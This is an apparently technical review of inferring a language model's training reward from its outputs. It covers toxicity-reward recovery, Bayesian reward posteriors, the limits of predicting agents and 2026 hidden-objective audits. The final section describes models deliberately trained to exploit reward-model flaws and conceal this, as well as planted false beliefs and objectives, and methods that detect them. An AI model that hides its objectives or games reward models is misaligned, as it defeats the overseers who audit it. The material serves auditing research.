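The constant cancels when the learner compares two replies to the same prompt. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a learner that does not know β cannot find the reward's scale.

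Suppose the reference model replies politely 20% of the time and rudely otherwise, and the trained model replies politely 40% of the time. The reward for politeness exceeds the reward for rudeness by

β × [ln(0.4/0.2) − ln(0.6/0.8)] = 0.98β.

Training encouraged politeness, although the trained model is still rude more often than not. A learner that saw only the trained model's replies would calculate ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and infer that training discouraged politeness. If each reply is a single token, sampling both models at a temperature of 1.4 divides the log-odds by 1.4, so a learner that ignored the temperature would estimate 0.70β.

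The formula applies to whole replies rather than to single tokens. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, in a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, a single token's log-probability combines the task reward with potential shaping. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that, when the model is an agent in an environment that responds randomly, the ratio of the two policies does not give the exact reward even for a whole trajectory, because the values of intermediate states do not cancel.

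### Reconstructing a known reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used rewards from a toxicity classifier to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover this reward by training a new scoring function to score non-toxic text higher than toxic text.

The recovered rewards classified labelled sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the true reward. A perfect copy of the true reward would have made the same mistakes as the classifier, and so would have had the same accuracy. The test therefore measures how well the recovered rewards detect toxicity, which is not quite the same as how well they reproduce the training reward.

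A simpler demonstration used non-toxic outputs from the trained model as good examples and toxic outputs from the earlier model as bad ones. An auditor could not sort the outputs this way without already suspecting that training had targeted toxicity.

Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the 60 reward models that one method produced over 60 passes through the data. Eight classified text about equally well but scored it differently, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. The researchers suggest that these differences reflect different human preferences. But part of the difference may be a harmless constant added to every score, which can turn a reward for non-toxic text into a penalty for toxic text. The models also came from successive passes rather than separate runs, so they are not independent.

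Finally, they retrained the original models using the recovered rewards. Across 15 seeds, the smaller model's toxicity ratio on one test averaged 0.041 after this training, compared with 0.042 after training on the true reward and 0.056 before either.

### The Alignment Auditor: a posterior over rewards

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a posterior over rewards instead of a single reward. They again trained against a toxicity classifier, using seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they sampled a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model and another from the original.

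The reward R is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal representation of the text. Each weight has a normal prior centred on zero. For a text o⁺ from the trained model and a text o⁻ from the original, the likelihood is

1 / (1 + exp(−α × [R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)])),

where α is a fixed number.

This formula normally describes a person choosing between two texts, but the politeness example shows why it can also be correct when nobody made such a choice. Suppose the learner sees one polite and one rude reply, and knows only that each model wrote one of them. The probability that the trained model writes the polite reply and the original writes the rude one is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The probability that the trained model wrote the polite reply is then 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. The likelihood gives the same figure for a reward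 difference of 0.98β if α = 1/β. In general, the likelihood is exact if the original model was the reference, training reached its optimum, and the samples follow the models' full probabilities. Bou and colleagues used a common sampling method that leaves out improbable tokens, so the likelihood is approximate for their samples.

The table gives results for the two Llama models. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model's text gets the higher reward. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good text scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The helpfulness test used a different true reward and different prompts.

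| Measure | Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | Toxicity, 8 billion | Helpfulness, 1 billion | Helpfulness, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| AUC for single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Even the true reward would not reach a pairwise accuracy of 1. In the politeness example, both replies are of the same kind in 56% of pairs, and the true reward does no better than chance on those, so its overall accuracy is 0.32 + 0.56/2 = 0.60. An accuracy of 0.75 may therefore be close to the maximum or well below it, depending on how much training changed the model.

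Bou and colleagues also report that the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.053 for the smaller model's toxicity pairs. This score is too low to fit the accuracy in the table. A wrong prediction gives the correct answer a probability below one half, so its squared error is above 0.25. If 25% of predictions are wrong, the Brier score must be at least 0.06. The two figures must come from different probabilities or definitions, so the calibration claim is hard to assess.

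### Does a narrower posterior mean less ambiguity?

The second stage tests how far the posterior can be trusted. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's width by its log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. The log-determinant fell in every round, which they interpret as reduced non-identifiability. In a comparison on the smaller Llama model, a single round of inference gave a log-determinant of −196 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.760, while five rounds gave −897 and 0.752.

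With exact Bayesian inference, the posterior is the same whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. If both versions used the same pairs, the difference must come from the approximation or the optimisation, which ran for five times as many steps in the five-round version. If the single-round version used fewer pairs, the difference may arise just because more data reduce sampling uncertainty. The change is smaller than it looks because the log-determinant adds up over all the weights. With 2,000 weights, for example, a fall of 701 means that each weight's variance typically fell by 30%.

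The approximation can also hide ambiguity, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so the pairs determine only the sum of their weights. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the data measure the sum with a variance of 0.01. In the exact posterior, the difference between the weights keeps its prior variance of 2, because the data contain no information about it. The approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/101, so the variance of the difference falls about a hundredfold, to about 0.02.

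The auditor also uses the posterior to flag texts whose reward is uncertain. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the reward identified the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. The AUC was about 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward and close to chance for a toxicity classifier.

They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data, and concluded that the method detects when its inferred reward is unreliable. But most of this correlation is built into the method. The reward's variance is calculated by multiplying each weight's variance by the square of its feature and adding the results, and the features are scaled so that the average training text is at zero. Unusual texts would therefore have a high variance even under the prior, before the learner had seen any pairs. The variance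 is useful as a warning about unusual inputs, but the correlation doesn't show that the posterior contains all the plausible rewards.

The posterior can only contain rewards from the chosen class, and here every reward in that class depends only on the reply, not on the prompt. Suppose training rewarded agreeing with the user. "Yes, that's right" should then score high when the user states an opinion and low when the user doubts it, but every reward in this class gives it the same score in both cases. More data would narrow the posterior around a wrong reward. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on fixed features is restrictive, and suggest more flexible ones.

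### Training with the inferred reward

In the third stage, Bou and colleagues train the original model on the average reward from the posterior. Training with the posteriors from rounds two to five reduced toxicity on held-out prompts about as much as training with the true reward, on average over five runs. With the round-one posterior, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And".

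This test is harder to pass than classification because training can expose flaws in a reward that looks accurate on existing text. But passing it shows only that the inferred reward leads to similar behaviour on the measured outcome. If the original training had also encouraged the model to recommend a particular brand, an inferred reward that left this out could still reduce toxicity just as well.

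### Learning from failures

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs, called failures, that the learner misjudges or scores almost equally. A standard max-margin method requires the trained model's text to score higher than the original model's by a fixed margin, 0.8 in the experiments. The failure-aware method requires a larger margin on failures and adds a second reward component to correct them. A max-entropy version uses a likelihood like the one above and penalises failures more heavily. The learner identifies failures using either true toxicity labels or small differences between its own scores.

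The experiments used four models from three families, with up to 410 million parameters, and 20,000 pairs collected for each family. The table shows the results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In this version, the STARC distance from the true reward runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Max-entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
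| Failure-aware max-margin, using labels | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failure-aware max-entropy, using labels | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware max-margin, without labels | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware max-entropy, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels comes closest to the true reward, but in their table both versions without labels are further from it than the standard methods. The method in the last row has the best AUC and the second-worst distance, so a reward can get better at detecting toxicity while becoming less like the reward used in training. Only the versions with labels came closer to the true reward, and an auditor investigating an unknown objective would not have those labels.

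The paper also claims to prove that failures reduce non-identifiability. In the max-margin case, the proof shows that a larger margin excludes some weights that the smaller margin allowed. But suppose every margin is 0.8, a set of weights satisfies them all, and the method then raises the margin on failures to 1.6. Doubling all the weights satisfies the new margins without changing how any pair of texts is ranked. The larger margin rules out some scales for the weights, but the learner could not determine the scale anyway, and every ranking that was possible before is still possible. A limit on the size of the weights could change this, but the theorem does not include one.

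The max-entropy proof has a similar weakness. It shows that increasing the penalty on failures shrinks the set of weights whose loss stays below a fixed threshold. Doubling the loss on every pair would also shrink this set, without adding any information about the reward.

Patel and colleagues also conclude that the variance across seeds cannot increase. A smaller set of possible rewards does not guarantee this, because the variance depends on which rewards the algorithm picks from the set. In the table, the STARC distance has a larger spread for all four failure-aware versions than for the standard methods.

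The method did better when its inferred reward was used for training. Toxicity fell to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the true reward. This is evidence that the failure-aware reward helps reduce toxicity, but not that it is the only reward consistent with the pairs.

### Predicting behaviour in a changed environment

In all three studies, the researchers chose the true reward, and most of the tests used the same kind of text as the training. An auditor usually wants to know how a model will behave in situations the tests did not cover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this behaviour can be impossible to predict, even for an observer who knows the agent's goals.

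They assume that the agent has a world model, a set of cause-and-effect relationships that it uses to predict the results of its actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility under this model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every action in the training environment. The observer sees the actions, the circumstances and the utility (between 0 and 1), but not the world model.

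In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. A second drug then gives every patient this blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose?

For the 40% who already had this blood pressure, nothing changes, and treatment 1 leads by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at this blood pressure, so the agent's model could favour either treatment for all of them. The total advantage of treatment 1 under the agent's model is therefore anywhere from

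0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

The range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If 80% of patients in training had shared this blood pressure, with the same success rates, the range would be 0.2 to 0.6 and the observer could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds are the best possible for this kind of change. Whenever the range includes both negative and positive values, two world models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices. Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range. The table shows how the lower bounds in the example change under other assumptions. A positive lower bound would rule out the other treatment.

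| What the observer assumes | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities may be slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90% of cases where the patient is healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The change is unknown, except that 90% of patients now have this blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
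| The change is completely unknown | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, past behaviour provides no information about the agent's choice. The same is true if the agent pursues a different goal from the one the observer measures, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. This second problem is the usual one for a language model, because the auditor has to infer the goal as well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even an observer with unlimited data on behaviour cannot separate a reward from the planner that pursues it.

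Some questions about an agent cannot be answered by observing its behaviour in training. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person it affects would have been equally well off as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour can never show that its decisions are unfair by this definition under its own world model, or that they are close to fair.

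These limits apply to an observer who sees only behaviour and assumes nothing more about the agent's world model. They do not show that prediction usually fails, since an agent may well have a simple world model that generalises as people expect. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing part of the causal structure can tighten the bounds.

### Audits of hidden objectives in 2026

It is still an open question when behaviour is enough to identify a model's reward, according to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026). Two other papers from 2026 continue to infer rewards from outputs. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a trained model's objective as a separate reward network, then searches this network for features that correspond to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted. *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for reasoning steps from an expert model's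 outputs, without access to the expert's probabilities or true reward. The reward is meant for further training rather than auditing.

Outputs are less useful for inferring a model's objective when the model has learned to hide it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) studies a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it does so. The method adds a second "personality" that can use the model's internal states and reports on its behaviour. It detected the exploitation with 96% accuracy, compared with a reported baseline of almost zero.

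*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. Researchers had given one model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, including that they favour recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to hide them. The tokens that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of these beliefs. The method needs the scores from both models. These scores reveal more than a sample of replies because they include tokens that the model rarely writes.

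Studies of models' internal states more often repeat their experiments across seeds. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in models from two families and searched the models' activations for them. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, with three seeds for each family. The researchers knew which objective they had planted and compared text that showed it with text that did not, so the result does not measure how often an auditor would find an unexpected objective.

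When a reward is inferred from a language model's outputs, a full repetition would vary the sampled replies, the reward learner's seed and the seed used to train the language model. An auditor can easily sample new replies and change the learner's seed, but changing the training seed requires training the model again, which an outside auditor usually cannot do.
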